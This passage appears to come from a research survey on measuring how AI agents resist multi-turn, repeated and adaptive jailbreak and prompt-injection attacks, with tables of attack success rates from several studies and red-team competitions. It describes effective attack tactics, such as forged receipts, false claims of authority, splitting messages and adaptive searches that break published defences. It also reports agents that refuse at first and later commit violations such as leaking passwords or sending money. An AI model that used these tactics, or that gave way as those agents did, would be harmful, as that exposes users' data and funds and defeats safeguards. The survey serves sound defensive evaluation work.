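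The survival product counts a case as lost if any turn fails. *SEMA-Auto* (2026), which presents a method for multi-turn jailbreaks, scores only the last turn, on the grounds that counting every turn gives one attack several chances. That is a fair way to compare attack methods, and *MT-JailBench* (2026) also warns that one method may beat another only because it has a larger search budget. But for agents that act, any failure should count, because refusing on turn five doesn't undo sending the attacker money on turn two. The fair comparison is then with an attacker who gets as many separate attempts as there are turns.

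### Fifteen informed attempts

Jain and colleagues ran the most detailed study of informed attempts. They wrote 21 scenarios in which an agent does a task such as reviewing a vendor, drafting replies to support tickets or approving code while an attacker controls some of the text it reads. Eleven scenarios involve injected instructions, six involve leaks of private data, and the rest cover insecure output, unapproved software and theft of the agent's own instructions. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. The study ran five battles for each pairing in each scenario, 945 in total.

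A battle has up to fifteen rounds. The agent starts each round in a fresh session, while the attacker keeps its earlier messages, the agent's replies and feedback from the scoring program. The attacker can therefore learn from earlier attempts, but the results don't directly measure whether an agent would give in over a long conversation. The agents also had no working tools, so the program checked what they wrote, such as a verdict or a list of actions.

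The researchers scored the same battles as if they had stopped earlier, which gives the attack success rate for each defender at several cutoffs:

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

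A one-round test would have rated all three models at least 99% safe. The attacker's success rate was still rising at fifteen rounds, so more rounds could push it above the figures in the last row. Thirteen battles ended early for technical reasons. If the attacker had won all of them, its overall success rate would be 12.8% instead of 11.4%.

The rise alone doesn't show that the attackers learned anything, because a steady flip rate of 0.8% per round would add up to the same 11.4%, and 0.8% is within the margin of error of the first-round result. Better evidence comes from the experiment where attackers won 13 of 36 battles when they could see their history and none when they couldn't. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the agent approved code that the attacker had actually repaired, but 11 against 0 is still a large difference. With 36 battles, the true win rate without history could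 be as high as 9.6%.

Learning seems to have helped quickly. The table implies that about 1.7% of the surviving battles flipped in each of rounds two and three, and less than 1% in each later round. The drop could also have occurred because the weakest scenarios flipped first. The first-round rate is low partly because Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios so that attacks could succeed over several rounds. The gap between one round and fifteen might be smaller on a benchmark without this tuning.

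The rates depend heavily on which model attacks. Opus won 53 of its 315 battles as attacker, Gemini won 38, and GPT-5.4 won 17. A model may attack badly because it lacks skill or because it refuses to write some attacks, and either would make the defenders look safer.

As defenders, Opus had 25 losses and GPT-5.4 had 30 in 315 battles, a gap that chance easily explains. But 9 of Opus's losses came from one scenario, in which a coding assistant holds a previous user's password, and GPT-5.4 lost that scenario only once. GPT-5.4 lost more often when reviewing code and handling support tickets. In a larger repeat of the password scenario, Opus lost 30 of 60 battles and GPT-5.4 lost 6. Gemini lost only 3 of 60 battles in the password scenario, but it accepted a forged change to a paper's review scores in 26 of 60, which Opus never did. Jain and colleagues chose these scenarios for the repeat because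 the first results looked striking. Gaps chosen this way usually shrink the second time, but both remained large.

A company whose coding assistant handles passwords would therefore learn little from the totals. The order of the top two models also depends on the success criterion. Under a broader criterion, which searches everything the agent wrote for forbidden strings, Opus lost 48 battles and GPT-5.4 lost 34. In some of the additional losses, the agent only repeated a string the attacker had supplied, so the broader count isn't necessarily better.

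The same split appeared when the researchers tried a defence, a paragraph telling the agent to trust the original material over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, this cut successful attacks from 110 in 270 battles to 70. In two scenarios built on false claims of authority, they fell from 23 in 90 battles to none, but in the password scenario they stayed at 18 in 45.

### After the first refusal

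*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in actual multi-turn conversations, which averaged 14.7 turns. A language model plays the user, and the agent has working tools and remembers the whole conversation. The benchmark has 35 scenarios in areas such as finance, software operations and office work, and 22 families of attack. The simulated user reads each reply before writing the next message. If the agent refuses, the user may rephrase the request, and if the agent asks for authorisation, the user may claim to have it already. Checks on the tools and the environment determine whether a forbidden action took place, and language models and people judge the cases the checks can't settle.

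The post-refusal failure rate is the share of conversations with an initial refusal in which the agent later commits the violation. It ranged from 5% to 60% across thirteen models. For six of them, the table shows this rate and the share of all adversarial conversations that ended in a violation when the user had one turn, four, eight or the benchmark's maximum.

| Model | Refused at first | Refusals that later failed | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full length |
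|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 5% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 8% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 16% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 34% | 7% | 14% | 22% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36% | 47% | 12% | 24% | 33% | 41% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 20% | 60% | 18% | 35% | 47% | 58% |

The post-refusal failure rate covers the whole rest of the conversation, so it is much higher than the flip rate for a single turn. If Claude Haiku 4.5's 47% failure rate were spread evenly over ten further turns, about 6% of the remaining refusals would flip on each turn.

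You can't tell from an agent's first refusal whether it will last. The agent has turned down one wording of a request, given what it knew at the time. Several turns later it may face a different wording, a claim that a manager has approved the action, or files that its own earlier tool calls have moved. Asif and colleagues also argue that a model's rate of first refusals can't stand in for its post-refusal failure rate. For ranking models, though, the first-refusal rate seems nearly sufficient. In their own figures, ranking the thirteen models by how often they first refused gives the same order as ranking them by how well their refusals lasted, except for one swapped pair of neighbours.

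That pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Claude Fable 5.2 almost never acted on the first instruction in *SayDo*, but it gave way in about a quarter of the remaining closed-loop episodes. The GPT models in the same test never gave way in 1,131 episodes with pushback, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reversed 49% of its closed-loop refusals. Across all models, pushback overturned 10% of first refusals in chat and 22% in closed-loop control. A developer who tests refusals only in chat could underestimate how often the same model will give way in closed-loop control.

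BLINDSPOT's numbers for the strongest models are inconsistent, so they warrant some caution. BLINDSPOT reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from refusal to violation in 4% of adversarial conversations, but that only 2% of its adversarial conversations ended in a violation. Claude Opus 4.6 has the same problem, with 6% and 4%. This inconsistency could explain a difference as small as 5% versus 8%, but not the large differences between strong and weak models.

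Much of the risk of violations comes from the simulated user's ability to react to the agent. When Asif and colleagues stopped the user from seeing the agent's replies, violations fell from 4% to 1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 41% to 25% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Every model did better against a user who couldn't adapt. This agrees with the history control in Adaptive Adversaries, although the agent in that study forgot each attempt, while the agents Asif and colleagues tested remembered everything.

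### Chains of harmless steps

Agents can also fail without first refusing, because no single request looks wrong. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) presents 483 cases in which a series of tool calls does damage that the separate calls would not. Every step but the last is harmless on its own, and even the last looks reasonable to an agent that ignores what the earlier ones did. The tests covered eight agents built on models from 2024 and 2025, so the measured failure rates are partly out of date.

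On average, the attack succeeded in 80.0% of cases on the first turn that asked for the final step, 88.9% by the second and 91.2% by the third. The ASR rises slowly because few cases remain after the first of these turns, but the flip rate is high. The attack succeeded on the second turn in almost half of the cases where it had failed on the first.

The defences show why it matters when a test stops. One was a prompt that told the agent to weigh harms against benefits before each tool call. Another, ToolShield, gave the agent safety guidelines drawn from earlier attacks in the same environments. The table gives GPT-4.1's protection rate with each.

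| Defence | First turn | Second turn | Third turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 7.5% | 6.6% |
| Harm-benefit prompt | 41.4% | 19.5% | 13.3% |
| ToolShield | 31.5% | 24.4% | 21.9% |

The harm-benefit prompt led ToolShield by ten points after one turn but trailed it by almost nine after three. Its flip rate at the second turn was 53%, compared with 23% for ToolShield. A developer who chose between the two on first-turn results would have picked the one that did worse after three turns. But ToolShield had learned from attacks in the same environments where the researchers tested it, so it might do worse in unfamiliar ones.

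These rates are close to a worst case. The attacker knew the tools and data in advance, and the agent had not agreed to the earlier steps of each conversation, which were a prepared history. In a smaller test on real tools, where the attacker had to discover the data, the full method succeeded in only about a third of cases. GPT-4.1 also served as judge after helping to write the attacks, and no human validated its verdicts.

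### How small one turn is

One more adversarial turn may not be a small shift. In research on image classifiers, a small change has a measurable size, such as the most that any pixel may change, but a turn has no such limit. The next message can contain a forged approval, a long false document or an entirely new line of attack, so an agent that fails after one more message may have faced a much harder test.

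The objection is right that content matters a great deal. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants under a regulation that favoured certified suppliers, who charged nearly twice as much as the others. They varied how an employee pressured the assistant. In one version of the test, GPT-OSS-120B followed the rule 67% of the time when the employee bluntly overrode it, but only 9% of the time when the employee cited an urgent deadline. No model in that version followed the rule more than 9% of the time under the deadline.

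Extra turns may likewise help only certain attacks. *APort Vault* (2026) compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks on an agent that makes payments. At its middle levels of difficulty, attacks using forged receipts succeeded in 1 of 2,184 single-turn tries and 112 of 2,183 multi-turn tries. False claims of authority went from 5 successes in 18,885 tries to 13 in 17,666, and most other kinds of attack hardly changed. Nearly all of the increase came from forged receipts, so a reader who saw only an average over all the attacks could wrongly conclude that conversation weakens the agent in general.

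An evaluator can isolate the effect of an extra turn by keeping the wording the same. *The Follow-Up Effect* (2026) does this with models that approve or deny customers' requests. In one version, the customer sends an unverified claim after a denial. In the others, the same claim is either part of the original request or sent separately after a neutral acknowledgement. The models were often more likely to approve when the claim came separately. Comparing the claim sent after an acknowledgement with the claim included in the request showed six statistically significant gaps, five of which remained significant when the analysis allowed for differences between whole policies. Splitting a message in two can therefore help an attacker even when it adds no new argument.

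As another baseline, Okamoto and colleagues followed some answers with a plain request to double-check. Assistants that had complied with the regulation still complied 80% to 100% of the time, so a message with no attack in it flipped up to a fifth of the good answers. If an adversarial message flips 25%, the attack may be responsible for only a small part of that. The neutral request also led many assistants that had broken the rule to correct themselves, though GLM 4.7 Flash mostly did the reverse, abandoning good answers and keeping bad ones. The chance to correct a mistake is much more useful when an assistant has only recommended a supplier than after an agent has sent the money.

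Agents can become worse at following constraints during long tasks, even with no attacker present. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) had agents plan trips under fixed constraints, then extended the work beyond fifty steps or made the tools unreliable. Agents followed the constraints less often after either change. A late failure in an adversarial conversation could therefore be partly due to its length, and a comparison with a harmless conversation of the same length would show how much.

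One more turn is still a small shift, because sending another message usually takes an attacker almost no effort. The flip rate depends on how the attacker writes that message as well as on the agent, so a rate of 25% under one attacker may be 5% under another. A one-turn protection rate also depends on how the first message is written, and it applies only if the attacker then gives up.

### When the conversation helps the agent

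A further turn can make an agent more resistant to attack. In the memory experiment by Jain and colleagues, the attacker won 57.4% of battles against agents without memory and 31.5% against agents that remembered the exchange. Nearly all of that difference came from one of the three scenarios, in which the agent had to extract tasks from a meeting transcript. There, memory cut the attacker's wins from 13 in 18 to 1 in 18. Wins fell only from 13 to 11 in the password scenario and stayed at 5 in the paper review. An attacker told to exploit the continuing conversation won only 14.8% of battles against agents with memory.

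An earlier refusal can also make a model more or less likely to comply with the next request. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, borrowed a sales technique in which someone asks for too much, gets a refusal and then asks for what they really wanted. Nine chat models received 60 modest requests, either on their own or after refusing a larger version. Claude Opus 5's compliance with the modest requests rose from 29.3% when they came alone to 65.8% after its own refusal. Compliance fell from 24.7% to 1.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 58.8% to 43.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

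The requests asked for critical opinions about institutions, which is very different from asking an agent to move money. When Jordan tried the technique on requests from public benchmarks, most of which sought something usable such as instructions or code, no model became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5 became less compliant. After answering one harmless question on the same topic, all nine models complied with the modest request less often, by 3.7 to 34.5 points. Using that condition as the baseline would have overstated how much the refusal helped the attacker.

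Jordan also cites an earlier study in which attacks succeeded in only 6.6% of conversations that opened with a refusal, compared with 54.7% of the others. Models are more likely to refuse at the start when a request is plainly harmful, and they would probably have kept refusing those requests anyway, so the gap doesn't show that refusing once strengthens a model's resistance. Jordan's experiment avoids this problem by giving each model the same request with and without the earlier refusal. The refusal helped the attacker on four models, hindered the attacker on three and made no clear difference on two.

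## From one attempt to many

The simplest way for an attacker to persist is to repeat the same attack in fresh sessions. An agent's average attack success rate doesn't show how much repetition will help the attacker.

Suppose a single attempt on some scenario succeeds with probability p. As in the rule of three, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

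1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The chance of at least one success in k attempts is close to k·p when k·p is small, so ten attempts at p = 0.1% give the attacker about a 1% chance. At p = 1%, the attacker has a 50% chance after 69 attempts and a 95% chance after about 300.

The formula works only if p is the same for every attempt. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this requires earlier attempts to leave the environment unchanged. If the first attack makes a bank lock the account, the second runs under different conditions. p also changes when attackers learn between attempts, as they did in the battles that Jain and colleagues ran.

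### At least once or every time

In tests of coding models, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It suits work where a program can check the answers and keep a good one. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) added a stricter measure, pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for jobs such as customer service where the agent has to succeed every time. The two measures are equal at k = 1, but pass@k rises and pass^k falls as k grows.

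Pass@k and pass^k also apply to attacks. If "success" means that the attack worked, pass@k is the attack success rate within k attempts, or ASR@k. If it means that the agent resisted, pass^k is the protection rate over k attempts, which is exactly 1 − ASR@k because an agent either resists all k attempts or fails at least once.

The names of metrics for repeated attempts are easy to mix up. *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures how dependable a jailbreak is, so it counts one as successful only if all k attempts work. This success rate falls as k grows, whereas ASR@k rises. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for agents, avoids the confusion by reporting ASR per attempt as its main figure and pass^k separately.

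An evaluator who has run n attempts on a scenario and seen c successes can estimate both measures for any k up to n:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k items out of n, so the first formula gives the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain a success. In the invented test from the first section, the attack on scenario 2 worked in one of three attempts. Two of the three possible pairs include that attempt, so pass@2 is 67%. Averaging over all ten scenarios gives an ASR@2 of 33%, compared with 30% from the first two attempts alone. The 33% estimate is better because it uses all thirty runs.

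Results on ordinary tasks show how much success rates can differ between scenarios. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. Newer models show the same pattern. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models twenty times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts, with 58.3%, but second on pass^20, with 46.9%. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once in twenty attempts, but its pass^20 was 17.6%.

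### Two agents with the same average

Agents E and F both have an attack success rate of 1%. Agent E has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the scenario, while Agent F always fails on one scenario in a hundred and never on the others. After ten attempts per scenario, the attacker has broken E on 9.6% of scenarios, and after a hundred, on 63.4%. F's rate stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes.

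The average alone is therefore a very poor guide to how often repeated attempts succeed. The curve 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ flattens as p rises, so for a given average, any spread in p between scenarios lowers ASR@k. Agent E, with no spread, is the worst case for the defender, and agent F is the best. An agent with an average of 1% could have an ASR@100 anywhere from 1% to 63%.

Repeating the test distinguishes E from F, as it did A from B. With two attempts on each of 1,000 scenarios, both attempts would succeed against F in about ten scenarios. Against E, only one such test in ten would include a scenario where both attempts succeed.

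Real agents fall somewhere between failing on the same requests every time and being equally likely to fail on any request. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) gave an agent called DrugAgent 50 harmful requests in each of three runs. It complied 50.0% of the time on average, and complied at least once on 72% of the requests. That second figure would have been 50% if the same requests had failed every time, and 87.5% if every request had been equally likely to fail in each run. The underlying model, tested without the agent software, complied in two of 150 answers (1.3%), both on the same request (2% of the requests).

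The spread of success rates across requests can also change while the average stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 answers from Llama 2, a 2023 model, to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 sampling settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 49 rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed, but they also gave many others a small chance of success where they had almost none before, and 49 attempts are enough to exploit a small chance.

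### Why averages can follow a power law

If each attempt on a single scenario succeeds with probability p, the chance that the agent is still unbroken shrinks exponentially, because every attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. In 2024, researchers averaged over many harmful requests and found that the share still unbroken after k attempts fell more slowly, roughly as a power law, k⁻ᵇ. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in attempts divides the share by the same factor.

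Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) that the two findings are compatible. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of breaking the agent on 90% of scenarios, a 1% chance on another 9%, a 0.1% chance on another 0.9%, and so on. The agent is still unbroken on 40.5% of scenarios after ten attempts, 4.2% after a hundred and 0.42% after a thousand. The number of unbroken scenarios in each group shrinks exponentially, but as one group runs out, the next, harder group makes up most of what is left. The total falls about tenfold for every tenfold increase in attempts, which is a power law with b = 1.

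More generally, k attempts break nearly all scenarios where p is well above 1/k and hardly any where it is well below, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of scenarios with p below 1/k. If the share of scenarios with p below x shrinks in proportion to xᵇ as x approaches zero, the unbroken share shrinks in proportion to k⁻ᵇ. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this, and also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law in the average implies this pattern in the hardest scenarios. Strictly, their law describes the negative logarithm of ASR@k, which nearly equals the unbroken share once most scenarios are broken.

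They checked the explanation on 2024 jailbreak data covering 159 harmful requests to versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B. For each individual request, the decline was exponential. The averages followed a power law for every model except Llama 3 8B, whose share of unbroken requests fell faster. The attack broke Llama on every request within the budget, so there were no nearly unbreakable requests to slow the decline.

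### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a hundred

The estimators for pass@k work only up to the number of attempts actually made. To go further, an evaluator has to assume something about how p varies between scenarios. A common choice is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(α − 1) · (1 − p)^(β − 1).

Its average is α/(α + β), and a small α puts many scenarios very close to zero. Averaging (1 − p)ᵏ over this distribution gives, for large k,

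ASR@k ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · k^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The unbroken share follows a power law with exponent α. The table compares agents E and F with two agents whose failure probabilities follow a Beta distribution, calculated with the exact formula. All four have an ASR of 1% on a single attempt.

| Failure probability across scenarios | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
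|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every scenario (agent E) | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| Beta with α = 1, β = 99 | 9.2% | 50.3% | 91.0% |
| Beta with α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | 7.0% | 21.7% | 37.3% |
| 100% on one scenario in a hundred (agent F) | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method. They make n attempts on each harmful request, count the successes, and find the α and β that make those counts most likely. They then start from the observed ASR@n and extrapolate to a larger number of attempts N:

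ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

If attacks have succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or 80%. With a larger α, the success rate rises faster as attempts increase. One passage in the paper has this backwards, but the formula is clear.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests with three kinds of attack, two chat models (GPT-4.1-mini and the older Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. The method predicted ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points when each request's observed success rate was put into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The simpler calculation fails because it treats a request with no observed successes as unbreakable. If p = 0.1%, all 100 attempts will fail about 90% of the time, but at least one of 1,000 attempts will succeed 63%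 of the time.

Developers who test only one attempt per request can also misjudge which attack will succeed more often over many attempts. On the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing the spelling of a request worked less often than a purpose-trained attack model. By 15 attempts, the spelling changes were succeeding more often, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the attack model.

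In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that there is a clean power law. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve across requests. That leaves fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does, so the exponent keeps rising as attempts accumulate. In the measurements, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off.

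Biroli fitted both forecasting models to attacks on two small Qwen models, using up to 100 altered versions of each of 400 requests, and compared the forecasts with results from up to 10,000 versions. The new model's estimates of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of 1.2, while the Beta method's were off by 1.7 on one Qwen model and 1.9 on the other. The new model also did better on requests held out of the fit, so its advantage is less likely to come only from having five parameters instead of two.

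The choice may hardly matter for modest extrapolations. On the smaller Qwen model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and by the time their accuracy differed, fewer than one request in a thousand was still unbroken. The difference would matter more for a strong agent facing a very large number of attempts, because a fixed exponent would then overstate how many scenarios remain unbroken. Nobody has yet shown which method fits agents. Biroli tested open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the attacks added random noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which outsiders can't do to a commercial agent.

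The size of the test set also limits any forecast. Once only one request remains unbroken, the rest of the curve depends on that request's p and becomes exponential. Biroli argues that this effect alone could explain reports of power laws giving way to exponentials. A test with 400 requests provides little evidence about weaknesses or strengths that appear in one scenario in 10,000.

### 1.8 million attacks on 22 models

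A public competition that the company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 shows how much results can differ between two counting rules. Nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models, either as the user or through injected instructions. They tried to make the agents commit 44 specific violations, such as disclosing another patient's medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attacks, of which over 60,000 succeeded.

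Gray Swan (2025) published an attack success rate for each model, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of chats. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

| Model | Successful attacks | Chats | Rate per chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 1,613 | 110,089 | 1.47% |
| GPT-4o | 2,415 | 100,109 | 2.41% |
| o3-mini | 3,073 | 72,599 | 4.23% |
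| Llama 3.3 70B | 4,951 | 76,228 | 6.49% |

Participants also got every model to commit all 44 violations. In the same set of chats, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a protection rate of 98.5% counted per chat and 0% counted per violation.

This is unsurprising given the number of attempts. If participants had divided their chats evenly among the violations, Claude would have faced about 2,500 chats for each one. At the average success rate of 1.47% per chat, each violation would be expected to occur about 37 times. Even a violation with one-twentieth of that success rate would have had an 84% chance of occurring at least once.

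The result doesn't depend on pooling thousands of people. Each of the top five participants recorded exactly 924 unique successes, which is 21 times 44, so each probably achieved all 44 violations on 21 of the models.

The count per violation can't rank the models because it gives all 22 the same score. The rate per chat can rank them, but it depends on who was attacking and what they tried, and a beginner's failed experiments make a model look safer. Zou and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 joined late in the competition, which may have inflated its rate. They also report an average ASR of 12.7%, with 5.7% for attacks by the user and 27.1% for injected instructions. This can't be an average of the models' rates per chat, because none of those exceeded 6.5%.

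Attackers need far fewer attempts when they start from attacks that have already worked. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 attacks from the competition and replayed them against 19 models, including two that had not taken part. With one query per violation, the attacks produced 20% to 60% of the violations, depending on the model. With ten queries, they produced close to 100% on most models.

A follow-up competition by Dziemian and colleagues gives some evidence of how failures spread across scenarios. The failure rate per chat ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. Participants broke Gemini on all 37 scenarios but Opus on only 13, in about 12,000 attempts. If Opus had been equally vulnerable in every scenario and participants had divided their attempts evenly, they would have broken it on about 30. Its failures therefore seem to have been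 concentrated, making it more like agent F than agent E. Some of the gap may come from uneven effort, because participants chose which scenarios to attack.

The number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts. Attackers can keep succeeding on one weak scenario indefinitely, so this growth doesn't mean they broke new scenarios at a steady pace. The 0.5% is also not directly comparable with the 1.47% from 2025, because most attacks in the later competition counted only if the agent's final answer also hid them from the user.

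### Comparing rates with different counting rules

Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a study that compared the best of 392 responses from one jailbreak method with a single response from an established one. The established method had produced a sequence of 500 attack texts for each request and used only the last. The researchers could have made the comparison fairer by counting a success if any of 392 of those texts worked, which would have given both methods the same number of chances.

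The critique also applies to claims that an elaborate jailbreak works better than sending the request unaltered. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, which allowed about 50 attempts each, had reported 88% for the best method on that model and less than 60% for most of the others. The two tests used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. The earlier comparison had measured its baseline with only one answer per request, which made all 17 methods look more effective than they were.

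Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge raises a false alarm on 3% of harmless runs, as in the earlier example, and its errors are independent. After 100 attempts per scenario, it would report at least one successful attack in 95% of scenarios, even for an agent that never fails. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which a model answered 50 unaltered harmful requests 100 times each. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer was 50%, 80% and 100% according to three automatic judges, and about 42% according to manual inspection.

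## Adaptive attackers and the worst case

Results on attacks written in advance can be a poor guide to how well an agent would resist an adaptive attacker. Researchers learned this from image classifiers more than ten years ago, and the way they measured robustness still shapes how people test agents.

### Robust accuracy

An image classifier is a program that identifies what a picture shows. Around 2013, researchers found that changes to the pixels too small for a person to notice could make a classifier give the wrong answer. They began to measure robust accuracy, the share of pictures a classifier gets right even under the worst change the attacker may make. If no pixel may change by more than ε, then

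robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ min over |δ| ≤ ε of 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ].

Here f is the classifier, xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ is its correct label and δ is the change. The term 1[...] equals 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. The formula takes the worst case over the allowed changes to each picture, so a picture counts as correct only if none of them fools the classifier. It then averages the results over all pictures.

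Researchers couldn't try every allowed change, so they had to search for a harmful one, and many defences looked strong only because the search was weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts how variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. Training a classifier on a fixed set of altered pictures didn't protect it against new ones. Repeating the search for the worst change throughout training did help, but only against the kind of change used in the search.

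With some defences, the classifier still made the same errors, but the attacker's program could no longer find them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) cites a 2019 guide that suggests checking for this by also trying attacks developed against a different model.

### No agreed size for a change in text

The limit ε works for pictures because a tiny change to the pixels leaves the correct label the same. Text has no such limit, since changing one digit of an account number can redirect a payment while a thousand extra words may change nothing. An attacker who emails an agent writes the whole email, so there is no original it has to resemble. When the agent uses tools, the attacker may control several documents, or one that the agent opens only after twenty steps, and there is no agreed way to combine these into a single measure of the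 attack's size.

One possible measure is the share of a page that the attacker may write. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) applies this measure to programs and AI judges that decide whether a security test has found a real flaw. For each share α, it gives the fraction of cases in which some forgery of that length or less turns a correct "no" into a "yes". Cases the judge already got wrong don't count. The resulting curve can be summarised by the area under it or by the α at which the error rate has reached half of its total rise. But a short forged approval may do more harm than a long argument, and length measures only how much room the attacker has.

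Evaluators can also test every defence against the same attacks. *AgentSecBench* (2026) makes one planted change per test case and runs each defence on the same cases, so that no defence faces stronger attacks than another. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out attackers who adapt. Most adaptive tests instead limit what the attacker may know and how many times they may query the agent, so the "worst case" is only the worst result that one attacker found within those limits.

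### From static to adaptive attacks

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They ran eight of the defences on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The static test used one of the benchmark's fixed attacks, while the adaptive test used an automated search that could query the defended agent up to 800 times per scenario and learn from its responses.

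Two of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks outside content to separate it from the user's instructions, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that content. With these defences, attack success rates rose from as low as 1% in the static test to above 95% in the adaptive one. The table also includes a filter called PIGuard and shows that how much the rate rises depends on the model. Each cell gives the static rate, then the adaptive rate.

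| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 25% → 100% | 4% → 99% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% |

GPT-5 Mini had a 0% attack success rate in every static test, so those tests couldn't show whether any defence helped it. Under adaptive attack, spotlighting seems to have helped, since the search succeeded in 47% of scenarios with it and 75% without. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a 28-point gap across 80 scenarios, but the search also varies a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. PIGuard held up better than the prompt defences on most models, but it cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's success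 on harmless tasks from 74% to 39%.

Some of the rise comes from the counting rule, because the static attack had one try per scenario and the search had up to 800. The extra tries alone probably don't explain most of the gap, though, since the attackers in the study by Jain and colleagues did much worse when they couldn't see their earlier attempts.

Knowing how the defence works also helps the attacker. The MELON defence runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios with no knowledge of MELON and in 95% with full knowledge of it.

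As a group, people were more successful than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with over 500 participants, and 29 of its scenarios were also in the automated test. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Among participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%. Much of the group's advantage therefore came from having many people try.

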